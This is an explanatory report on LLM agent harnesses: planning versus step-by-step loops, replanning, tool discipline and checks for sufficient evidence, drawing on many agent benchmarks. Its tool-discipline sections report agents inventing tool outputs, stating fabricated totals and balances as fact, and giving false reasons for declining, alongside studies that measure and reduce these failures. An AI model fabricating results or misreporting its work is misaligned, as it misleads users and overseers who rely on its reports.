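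Step limits don't test evidence either, and their effect on the user depends on what the harness does next. ReAct's fallback gives an answer that may look the same as one based on a successful search. LangGraph raises an error at its limit, so the user can at least see that the agent didn't finish. The tutorial sets this limit at 50 graph steps, or about 24 rounds. Eino's outer loop stops before the replanner has given an answer, so the last output is another plan.

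Abstention should depend on evidence more than any other ending, because the agent has to recognise what it lacks. In IM-Chat, one of the assistant's tools needs the temperature and humidity of both the machine and the factory, and a rule forbids the Supervisor from guessing a missing value. When a value is missing, the Supervisor returns "respond", the same word it uses when the results are sufficient. The next model call then has to work out from the history whether to give advice or to tell the worker that a value is missing. StructAgent has a separate signal for tasks the agent considers impossible, so its harness can distinguish giving up from finishing.

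## Does an explicit plan work better than choosing each step as it comes?

In comparisons of planned agents with step-by-step ones such as ReAct, the better design depended on the task. Choosing each step worked better on industrial maintenance questions. Full plans were just as accurate on database questions and used fewer tokens, and agents that split a task into subgoals did better on household and coding tasks.

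### The arguments on each side

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building plan-first systems, argues that ReAct's cost and delay add up because it calls a model for every action. A ReAct agent can also get stuck repeating a failed tool call. A plan lets cheaper models carry out the steps, some of them in parallel, and lets people check the plan before the agent acts.

In the architects example, replanning after every step took 13 calls, compared with five for ReAct, so a plan saves calls only if the loop rarely revises it. LLMCompiler's speed-up came mostly from searching in parallel, which an agent can do without a plan.

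The main objection to an explicit plan is that the planner commits to its steps before seeing any results. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from IBM, includes a question asking for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The chiller drew no power in the days before the forecast period because it wasn't running, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough data. If the plan is to fetch the readings, run a forecast and report it, the forecast step is useless once the readings come back. A step-by-step agent can see the zeros and stop, but a replanner has to make another call to do so.

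Newer models may also have less need for a separate planner, because they plan in their own reasoning. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models inside a ReAct loop. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason at length before they answer, wrote correct plans for 94% and 91% of planning problems. GPT-4o did so for 20% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 60%. Two other reasoning models scored below 20%, so reasoning at length wasn't enough on its own.

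Better planning didn't lead to better results on 55 household tasks from ALFWorld. DeepSeek-R1 completed 84% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 89%, while GPT-4o completed 89% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95%. These models are now old, and none of the comparisons below uses the strongest models of late 2026.

### Comparisons on the same tools

AssetOpsBench has 141 questions about chillers and air-handling units. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders. In one setup, a supervisor running a ReAct loop calls the specialists one at a time. In the other, adapted from ReWOO, a planner writes a graph of steps and the harness runs it. GPT-4.1 completed 65% of tasks under the supervisor, the highest score in that setup, but only 38% with a graph. The best score any model reached with a graph was 46%.

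The planned runs usually took fewer steps but weren't reliably faster. On tasks that needed several specialists, GPT-4.1 averaged 6.4 steps without a plan and 2.9 with one, and its time fell from 218 seconds to 180. Llama 4 Maverick also took slightly fewer steps with a plan, but its time rose from 137 seconds to 377.

This result is stronger evidence against fixed plans than against replanning, since ReWOO writes its whole plan before any tool runs. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared choosing one tool call at a time with making a full plan and revising it only when a tool call fails. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on about 2,000 questions on structured knowledge bases and 1,000 built from HotpotQA.

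Otani and colleagues found no statistical evidence that choosing each step as it came was more accurate than following a full plan, even on questions with long chains of dependent steps. They found the same when they made the tools less forgiving, for instance by having a search return one document instead of ten. The full plan used between a third and a half as many tokens as choosing each step. They suggest that plans looked brittle in earlier studies because many of the agents in those studies had no way to recover from a failure.

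However, their tools made failures easy to detect. A knowledge-base call counted as failed if it returned no valid result, and the search tool gave an answer only if it found supporting evidence. Open-web searches seldom show failure so clearly. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison. It tests several agent designs on four benchmarks with three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B), with the same limit on actions per run for every design. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the three models.

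| Benchmark | ReAct | Fixed plan | Plan with replanner | Subgoals given to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 36.2 | 54.0 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 23.0 | 30.7 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| WebArena (website tasks) | 36.8 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Mind2Web (website tasks) | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

The loop with a replanner beat ReAct in eight of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and the subgoal design beat it in ten. Another design ran up to four candidate plans and had a judge pick the best run, so part of its advantage could come from more attempts. To test this, Oota and colleagues also ran ReAct three times and had the same judge pick a run. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek, repeated ReAct reached 53%, while the design with several plans reached 92%. On SWE-bench, repeated ReAct scored slightly higher.

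It isn't clear that the plans themselves produced these gains. Giving a plan to an ordinary ReAct agent changed its success rate by less than five points in every pairing, and the agent often departed from the plan. An automatic check found that only 12% to 45% of runs outside WebArena carried out the steps in order, but it agreed only modestly with human annotators, who also agreed only modestly with each other.

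Plan quality was also only weakly related to success. On ALFWorld, the correlation between a judge's plan score and the outcome never exceeded 0.18. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's subgoal plans had about 14 parts and the agent completed 16% of them, yet no other design did better with that model. How the harness divides the work may matter more than what the plan contains.

Evidence from single systems is also mixed. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on biology software. Merging its planner and executor into one agent cut its success rate from 88.9% to 65.4% and raised its costs by 55%, as the merged agent fell back on trial and error. *HiPER* (2026) reports the opposite for an untrained model of 1.5 billion parameters, whose success rate on ALFWorld fell from 8.3% to 2.9% when it was prompted to plan first. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method,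 the planning version scored 13.1 points higher than the ReAct version. A small model may have to learn the planning format before it benefits from using it.

### What a good plan leaves unsolved

An agent that follows an explicit plan can fail because the plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. To separate these causes, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents plans based on human experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live websites, so that any remaining failures would come mostly from execution. GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. They conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

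In one task, the agent had to find the deals for the Great Escape theme park on the Six Flags website. It made a sensible plan to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The agent found the menu of parks but failed three times to select the right entry and never reached the deals. Across all tasks, 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go straight to a web address led to a page that didn't exist.

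The model's own plans also had weaknesses. They averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of their steps matched no step in the human plans. Asking for the plan in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, reduced the unmatched share to 15%. Agents following the PDDL plans did almost as well as those following human plans.

One round of replanning raised task success substantially for GPT-5-nano but little for Gemini. The revised plans resembled the human plans less, with direct matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an agent writes more workable steps once it has explored the site. But a new plan also gives the agent more chances to act, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

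### What replanning can buy

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. All ten then succeed in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). A replanner that detected and repaired every failure would raise this to 100%.

A real replanner misses some failures, and some of its repairs don't work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a step's overall chance of success as *p* + (1 − *p*)*cr*, where *p* is the chance that the step succeeds without repair, *c* is the share of failures the check catches, and *r* is the share of caught failures the agent repairs.

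| Failures caught | Caught failures repaired | Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 75% | 95.75% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 73% |
| 100% | 75% | 98.75% | 88% |

False alarms reduce the gain further. If the check wrongly flags a share *f* of correct steps and the agent breaks a share *b* of those, the first term shrinks to *p*(1 − *fb*). In the 20% row, if the check flags 5% of correct steps and the agent breaks half of them, success on all ten steps falls to about 50%, which is worse than having no replanner.

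The 20% and 75% were measured on a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks, where the agent's checker flagged eight of 40 faulty results and the agent repaired six of those eight. The checker raised no false alarms on 357 correct results. The six repairs added 1.5 points to the score. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells the agent in the study. The checker reviewed finished spreadsheets, so a replanner that reads search results could have very different rates.

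Dastidar also tested the agent on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can need long chains of tool calls. The planner revised its plan on about 38% of them, mostly to recover from a failed source. The agent answered 75.2% correctly on a single attempt, which replaces the 77.6% in an earlier company report. Leni estimates that the same base model scores about 60% with minimal tools and about 70% with a planner and executors.

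Those two estimates come from internal runs, and Dastidar acknowledges that Leni never ran a ReAct agent with the same model and tools. The 38% measures how often the agent changed its plan, but not how many wrong answers the changes prevented.

Catching failures is hard because the replanner depends on what other parts of the system report. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues point out that an agent can misreport the state of the world. They distinguish a failed call, which a retry may fix, from an action that succeeds but violates the plan. For example, a travel-booking agent might book a flight that lands after the traveller's meeting. The booking site would report success, so the harness would need a separate check to detect the clash.

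### Removing the replanner

The most direct way to measure a replanner's value is to rerun the same tasks without it. Success drops most when one failed step causes later steps to fail. *Atomic Policy* (2026) reports that a robot's success on tabletop tasks fell from 64.0% to 17.8% without replanning, because a missed grasp or a half-open drawer made later steps fail. On a block-pushing task with more independent steps, success fell only from 78.7% to 64.4%.

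Removing the replanner can do less harm when an agent has other ways to recover. In *AEROS* (2026), a robot system without its replanner lost only 5.7 points on average, but it could still retry failed steps and use fallback actions. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an agent for graphical interfaces fell from 28.2% to 23.6% without replanning, but the component removed also tracked progress. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) estimates the loss by replaying recorded runs under changed rules, which can't show how the agent would have behaved without a replanner.

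Oota and colleagues similarly compared fixed plans with revised ones and found that replanning didn't always help. It improved DeepSeek's results on all four benchmarks but Qwen's only on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, Qwen solved 30.3% of tasks with a fixed plan and 23.9% with a replanner.

This may be partly because a new plan discards parts of the old one that were still good. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites tests on travel itineraries in which repairing a plan preserved 86% to 92% of its content, while full replanning preserved 57% to 65%. Full replanning succeeded more often only when the strongest model faced several disruptions at once. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) likewise found that planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning.

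Another possible reason is that the replanner accepts unfinished work. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with a replanner, the agents completed every step they had planned, yet 34% to 45% of the tasks failed, depending on the model.

None of these studies compares ReAct with a replanning loop on open-web research, with the same frontier model and budget for both. That is the comparison developers of deep-research products would need most.

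## What is tool discipline, and how do agents lose it?

The results that reach a replanner depend on tool discipline, which means calling the right tool with valid arguments, not repeating useless calls, and reporting results and failures accurately.

### The parts of tool discipline

An agent has to choose a tool that exists and suits the step. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this by asking a model for the current time in a named village while giving it no tools. A typical failure is to make up a function called get_current_time, along with its output. In another version, the model has a tool that can't answer the question.

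The arguments must be valid too. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. In one, the Haystack framework crashed because it passed unsupported arguments to a search database. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes argument names that a tool doesn't define from wrong values under valid names. If an agent searches for Peter Hall's birth year when the question refers to Jørn Utzon, the value is wrong, but a check of names and types won't catch it.

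Next, the agent has to recognize what the tool actually returned. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately damaged the results that agents received. One agent got only half the rows of a table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

An agent also shouldn't repeat an equivalent call when nothing has changed. The software around the model can also cause repetition. Shah and colleagues describe a fault in Langflow, a tool for building agents, where a wrong setting caused the whole pipeline to run several times, duplicating its tool calls.

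If a source fails, the agent should switch to another. Every task that Kaynar and colleagues set had a second route to the answer, but when the operating system denied access to a resource, which no retry could fix, agents reached the right answer in only 6.6% of runs. In 78.1%, they gave no answer or reported that the data were unavailable, which was honest but left the second route unused.

Finally, an agent must never invent a result. Some models write a simulated result instead of calling the tool, which Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) call "tool bypass" in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. A model can also invent a result after a real call. In an example from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a bank tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, and the model tells the user the balance is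 $4,182.30.

Such failures are common when tools malfunction. Kaynar and colleagues ran four models 2,100 times with faults in their tools, and 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model, ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from the faults and answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%), but it fabricated answers more than three times as often.

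### A benchmark with 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents stay disciplined over a long task. Its 327 questions are about the records of an invented retailer. In one, the agent is given the ID of a delivery attempt and must find which account paid for the purchase. A valid route takes eight tool calls, from the delivery attempt to the shipment, order, return request, return review, refund, payment authorisation, payment attempt and account.

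Every question needs at least five different tools, and the agent has 100 steps. It can't see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it has to search by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both. Each search returns up to 30 tools. Only 185 of the 1,665 work properly. Each of these has five unreliable look-alikes, whose descriptions state the fault, and three corrupted replacements, which appear only in a harder version of the test.

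Without the replacements, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of questions correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Qwen3-8B had trouble chaining calls together. It answered none of these questions correctly, but got 86% right on a separate set that needed only one call.

The scoring counts an answer only if a valid call produced that exact kind of information. This rules out lucky guesses, but it also rejects some answers that a user would accept. DeepSeek once returned the expected payment method ID and scored zero because it had read the ID from the field for the customer's default method. A customer doesn't have to use the default, so the rule is defensible. In another run, the harness blocked GPT-5.4 from looking up that same ID because it had come from the default field, although a real payment system would probably have accepted the call.

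### When a needed tool is blocked

In the harder version, the harness secretly blocks some working tools on valid routes, always leaving at least one route open. If the agent's search would have found a blocked tool, the harness returns replacements instead. Suppose it blocks the tool for looking up a refund's status. One replacement returns an error message, another returns an impossible value such as "tuna", and a third does a related job, such as looking up the order's status.

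GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Impossible values did the most harm. With the same tools blocked, every model in this comparison scored lowest when the replacements failed silently.

When the harness mixed all three kinds, agents passed a silently wrong value into a later call 42% of the time. They never did this with an error message, though they sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the failed call's output. They rarely called tools that did a related job, which made up at most 3% of the replacements they called. The models could evidently read a tool's description, but they trusted its results too easily. In one run, GPT-5.4 got an error from an account tool, tried a close variant, received "aaabbbundefined" and submitted that as the account number.

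### Leaving a valid route

To find where runs went wrong, Liu and colleagues labelled a tool call as progress if it produced a new value needed on some valid route. In the version without blocking, 72% of GPT-5.4's failed runs and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's made some progress, then took a step that was on no valid route and never progressed again.

Across four models, only 3% of failed runs started making progress again before failing. This figure doesn't show how often agents recover overall, because it excludes runs that recovered and reached the right answer.

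Before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped it make progress. Agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches, which accounted for 74% of the unproductive calls, while the useful tool had often appeared more than two searches earlier. But forgetting can't fully explain this, because a useful tool reappeared in recent results in 42.5% of cases after the agent had gone off course.

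Liu and colleagues told agents when their answer was wrong and asked them to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though this feedback relied on knowing the correct answer.

### How different models end a failed run

Each model had a characteristic way of ending a run that had gone wrong. The table leaves out runs that failed because of badly formatted calls.

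| Model | Most common ending | Share of failures, no blocking | Share of failures, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says it can't determine the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave up even though its prompt guaranteed that a valid route existed. Without that guarantee, giving up would often be the best of these outcomes, because the user at least learns that the agent failed. DeepSeek and Llama returned wrong values that look like successful answers. Some were made up, and others came from a real call that answered a different question.

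Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly wasted money and time. In one run it reached the right order on its fourth step, then spent almost all of its remaining steps searching for tools. It averaged 58 turns per question, compared with 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so not every model from the same developer does this. Liu and colleagues analysed how runs ended for only one model per family.

These differences matter to anyone who changes the model in an existing harness. An instruction to keep trying might help GPT-5.4 but would be a poor one for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

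### The same query 254 times

When Funnel, a marketing-data company, tried a new model in its internal data agent, it randomly assigned users' tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 (Catovic, 2026, *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*). GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1. But GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish.

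GLM repeated a single database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded. Catovic attributes the repetition in one of these runs, without saying which, to a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result. The model kept sending the same query to get the remaining rows, but the query could only return the same preview.

This is an anecdote from one company, and Catovic doesn't report how many runs the experiment included. But it shows how an unclear tool contract (the description of what a tool accepts and returns) can keep an agent in a loop. The model could see from the "success" status that the query had run, but not that the data were incomplete or that running it again wouldn't help. Funnel's saved instructions also named database tables and fields that didn't exist. These problems had been easy to overlook because Opus worked around most of them.

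### Safeguards in the harness

The simplest safeguard is a schema, a machine-readable list of each tool's arguments and their types. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting every call that names an unregistered tool or has arguments that don't match the tool's schema. This reliably stops calls to invented tools, but a search for the wrong architect would still pass.

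Results need a defined format as well. A typed result has separate fields for its status, its data and anything missing. If Funnel's tool had returned something like this invented example, the model would have had much less reason to repeat the query:

```
status: partial
rows_returned: 20
rows_total: 4312
next_step: request page 2; repeating this query returns the same rows
```

Sethi and colleagues measured how much the status field affects a model's honesty. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that always returned something unusable, and counted a reply as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. None of the replies were dishonest when the result had the status "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the value had been redacted. Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall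 rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%.

An error status should also include the type of error, because the right response depends on it. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a retry after a timeout worked half the time, so at least one of three retries would succeed in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³). No number of retries would work after a permission error, so the agent should switch to another source straight away.

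Duplicate detection must account for these error classes. A harness can put each call into a standard form, for example by sorting its arguments and removing extra spaces, then compare it with earlier calls. If the same call has already succeeded and nothing relevant has changed, the harness can return the stored result with a warning. It should still allow a retry after a timeout or a repeated check on a running job. Exact matching misses differently worded queries that request the same rows, so Catovic also recommends a limit on total calls.

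Code can check answers against tool results too. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any result, and recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved rows. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Part of that gain may come from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked for errors during the run. Recalculation alone wouldn't catch the $32,000 error, because the rows the agent retrieved do add up to $32,000.

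### Checking a repaired plan

A replanner can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. It might replace a failed step with a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or refer to a result that no step produces. *OceanMind* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ocean-data analysis system that validates every repaired plan before running it.

OceanMind's planner chooses from 125 tools, guided by 63 written procedures for common analyses. Ordinary code checks each call's tool name, arguments and references to earlier results. If a step fails, the planner receives the error, the old plan and the results so far. The repaired plan must then pass the same validation as the original, which covers four things:

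- tool names
- parameter contracts, meaning the arguments each tool accepts
- links to earlier results
- data scope, such as the region, period, depth and variables

Without the data scope check, a planner could "repair" a request for oxygen levels at the seabed by using surface data, which would run without an error. The system keeps valid results from the failed attempt so it doesn't repeat that work. In the benchmark, it could attempt at most two repairs. If it finds no valid repair, it stops with an explicit failure message.

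OceanMind passed 91.2% of 240 questions, while a ReAct agent with the same tools and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 64.2%. On the 32 hardest questions, OceanMind passed 90.6% and the ReAct agent passed 28.1%. The two scored almost the same on the 40 questions about detecting events such as marine heatwaves.

The comparison doesn't show how much validation contributed, because the ReAct agent lacked both validation and the written procedures. Zhang and colleagues derived the reference solutions from those procedures, which may have favoured their system.

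### Scoring plan adherence and tool use

Safeguards act during a run, but developers also need to find lapses afterwards. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose the Agent GPA framework, named after goal, plan and action. Instead of asking one model to review a whole run, it uses separate model judges for separate questions. Three of them bear directly on tool discipline:

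- **Plan adherence:** did the agent carry out the steps it planned, including any revised ones?
- **Tool selection:** did the plan choose the most suitable tool for each step?
- **Tool calling:** were the arguments valid, were the tool's preconditions met, and did the agent interpret the output faithfully?

Suppose an agent plans to search for Frank Gehry's birth year, runs the search, gets a page without the year and reports 1929 as though it came from the page. The agent followed the plan and chose a suitable tool, so only the tool-calling judge should mark it down.

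Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 runs of an open-source research agent, scoring each run from 0 to 3. With the two middle scores merged, the judges agreed with human scores on 86.4% of runs for plan adherence, 86.8% for tool selection and 72.5% for tool calling. A judge of the agent's efficiency agreed on only 35.6%.

Human annotators had marked 281 errors in these runs. The full set of judges caught 95% of them and correctly located 86%, while a single general judge caught at most 55% and located at most 49%. The specialised judges also raised many flags that matched no marked error, including almost half of the plan adherence flags. Some of these flags were real errors that the annotators had missed, so the false-alarm rate is probably lower than it looks.

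The marked errors also suggest that research agents need more help with tools than with planning. Jia and colleagues linked 128 of them to tool calling and 104 to tool selection, but only 14 to the quality of the plan, though one error could count under several headings. Similarly, Aghzal and colleagues found that web agents often failed even with good plans.

### Valid calls that leave the question unanswered

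An agent can make few invalid calls and still fail. On PlanBench-XL, 3.9% of Qwen3-14B's calls were invalid, compared with 6.3% of GPT-5.4's, but Qwen3-14B answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. A schema defines what a tool accepts, so a valid call can still return something other than the fact the user needs.

In one run, for example, Llama 3.3 70B was given a delivery attempt and asked for the authorisation status of the payment. It found the shipment, then the order, then the order's status, which was "refunded". It searched for tools once more, found none that matched, and answered "refunded", when the correct answer was "approved".

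In that run, Llama gave the status of the order when the question was about the payment. It used only tools that existed, every call was valid, and every result was accurate. It also didn't repeat a call or invent a value, so a harness can catch the mistake only by comparing what the agent found with the question.

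## How can a loop check that its evidence is sufficient?

A sufficiency check compares the evidence with the question before the agent answers. Even a perfect check wouldn't fully determine when the agent should stop, because it doesn't measure the resources the next search would use.

### Sufficient evidence and worthwhile searches

Evidence is sufficient if it supports an answer to the question. In the architects example, the results must contain all four facts. Whether to search again is a separate decision that depends on how much another search is likely to help and the resources it would use.

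Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, write the second question as an inequality. Let *V*₀ be the expected value of answering now, *V*₁ the expected value of answering after one more call, *c* the cost of that call, and λ the price of one unit of cost, measured in the same units as the answer's value. The agent should make the call if

*V*₁ − *V*₀ ≥ λ*c*

Feng and colleagues apply this comparison to choosing a set of tools before any of them runs, but it also works for searches. If an answer has value only when every required fact is present, *V*₁ − *V*₀ is the probability that the next call supplies all the facts still missing.

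Suppose a fully supported answer scores 1, an incomplete one scores 0, and each search subtracts 0.05. The agent has every fact except Frank Gehry's birth year, and a new query has a 60% chance of finding it. The expected gain of 0.6 is more than the 0.05 penalty, so the agent should search. If the architect were obscure and several queries had already failed, the chance might be only 3%. The expected gain of 0.03 would then be less than the penalty, so the agent should stop even though its evidence is insufficient, and report which fact is missing.

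Conversely, another search can be worth making even when the evidence already supports an answer. Suppose the agent has all four facts, but Jørn Utzon's birth year comes from a single page with a 2% chance of being wrong. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and a second search would reveal and correct any error. That search would raise the expected score by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, twice the 0.05 penalty for searching.

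Even a perfectly calibrated sufficiency score therefore can't determine the best stopping point by itself. On customer-service tasks, Feng and colleagues compared a rule that stops at a threshold of predicted sufficiency with one trained on the difference in payoff between stopping and continuing. The payoff rule did better in all ten settings they tried.

The inequality has its own weakness, which is that it accounts for only the next call. An agent that knows both facts about Utzon and neither about Gehry can't complete the set with one search, so the gain from that search is zero and the agent should stop under the inequality. Two searches might complete the set 80% of the time at a cost of 0.1, which is clearly worthwhile. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes the same flaw in rules for when an agent should escalate a task, and calls the missing term the "option value" of continuing.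 The remedy is to compare stopping with the best continuation of any length, as the payoff rule's training did.

An agent on the open web rarely knows these probabilities. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that web search helped models answer factual questions on average, but that the models' decisions about when to search were far from optimal. Most of the checks below therefore test only whether the evidence is sufficient, and rely on a budget to limit further searching.

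### Checks that read the model's own output

The earliest checks tested for signs that the model was ready to answer. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest sign, a fixed phrase in the model's output. Its method, IRCoT, alternates between writing one sentence of reasoning and searching with that sentence as the query. It stops when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps. It doesn't check whether the answer came from a document or a guess.

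In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced FLARE, which uses the model's confidence to decide when to search. The model drafts the next sentence without reading any documents, and FLARE checks the probability the model gave each token. If any probability is below a threshold, the harness searches for material related to the draft and the model rewrites the sentence. If the model is confident that Gehry was born in 1929, FLARE accepts the sentence without a source. FLARE also needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

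*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to grade their own work as they write. The model produces markers, called reflection tokens, that record whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, and how useful the response is. The support marker is the closest to an evidence check, but it applies only to what the model has written. A sentence naming Gehry as the museum's architect can therefore be fully supported while his birth year is still missing.

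### One verdict on all the evidence

*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents SIM-RAG, a system that uses a separate model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. After each round of searching, the main model drafts an answer and a rationale. A small critic model reads both, along with the question and the retrieved documents, and accepts or rejects the draft. If it rejects the draft, the system searches again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

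To train the critic, Yang and colleagues ran the system on questions with known answers and labelled a draft "accept" whenever it matched the known answer. The labels therefore depend only on correctness, so a right answer from memory, before any search, would count as a good example of when to stop.

With GPT-4 writing the answers, SIM-RAG matched 39.8% of HotpotQA's reference answers exactly, compared with 35.7% for a single search. The critic still made mistakes that lowered the score. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a version with a smaller critic scored about 30%, but it would have scored 47.2% if the critic had been given the correct answers.

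Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 critique its own drafts. On multi-hop questions it did clearly worse than a trained critic with only 783 million parameters, and they suspect it accepted too many wrong answers. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about loops in which one general-purpose model both writes the answer and judges whether it is ready.

A single verdict also gives the planner little guidance on what to search for next. The judge in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) gives a whole collection of papers one score from 0 to 1. This approach draws on the idea of "sufficient context" from Joren and colleagues (2025). A score of 0.6 shows that something is probably missing but doesn't identify it.

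*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a harness that tracks how useful each search has been. After several poor searches in a row, it instructs the model to stop. It can also require one more search if the model is about to stop too soon. However, a run of poor searches may mean that the evidence is complete or that the queries are bad.

### Checks that list what is missing

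An itemised check compares the evidence with a list of what the question requires. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that returns either "sufficient" or a list of gaps. One example asks which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in. Once a search has identified the director as Chris Columbus, the remaining gap is his country of birth, and the program adds that phrase to the question to form the next query. The judge may count only facts in the retrieved text, not facts from memory.

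With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and search method, S2G-RAG scored 43.3% on HotpotQA and SIM-RAG scored 32.7%. Some of the gain may come from another part of S2G-RAG's design, which keeps only the relevant sentences from each document.

Requiring an agent to name what is missing can also keep it from searching too much. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the agent continue only if it can name a specific missing fact or write a query aimed at one. If the agent can only ask for "more technical detail" or "additional context", it has to finish.

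The list may need to change during the search. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), the agent updates its list of needs after every observation. If a page shows that the opera house had two architects, the agent can add the need to find out which one the question means. The program checks that the agent has read every record it cites, but not whether the record supports the claim.

### How HALT works

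Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, leave the search agent unchanged and add a separate check after each round. HALT starts with a list of expected hop claims, each stating one fact that the evidence must establish. A small model, the verifier, compares every newly retrieved sentence with every claim and gives each pair one of three labels:

- **MATCH:** the sentence establishes the claim.
- **PARTIAL:** the sentence is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.
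- **NULL:** the sentence gives no support.

Each claim keeps the strongest label it has received so far. The harness ends the search only when every claim has the label MATCH. The table shows a possible search for the architects question.

| Round | What the search returns | Utzon designed the opera house | Utzon was born in 1918 | Gehry designed the museum | Gehry was born in 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
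| 1 | A page naming Utzon as architect | MATCH | NULL | NULL | NULL |
| 2 | Utzon's birth year | MATCH | MATCH | NULL | NULL |
| 3 | A page naming Gehry as architect | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | NULL |
| 4 | A biography of Gehry that describes his buildings | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | PARTIAL |
| 5 | Gehry's birth year | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH |

After round 4 the agent has run every search in its original plan, but HALT continues because one claim is still PARTIAL. It stops after round 5. The subtraction isn't on the list because it needs no evidence of its own.

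Roh and Han also tested a looser rule that stops at the first MATCH. This rule would end the architects search after round 1, as it did in 77% of HotpotQA runs.

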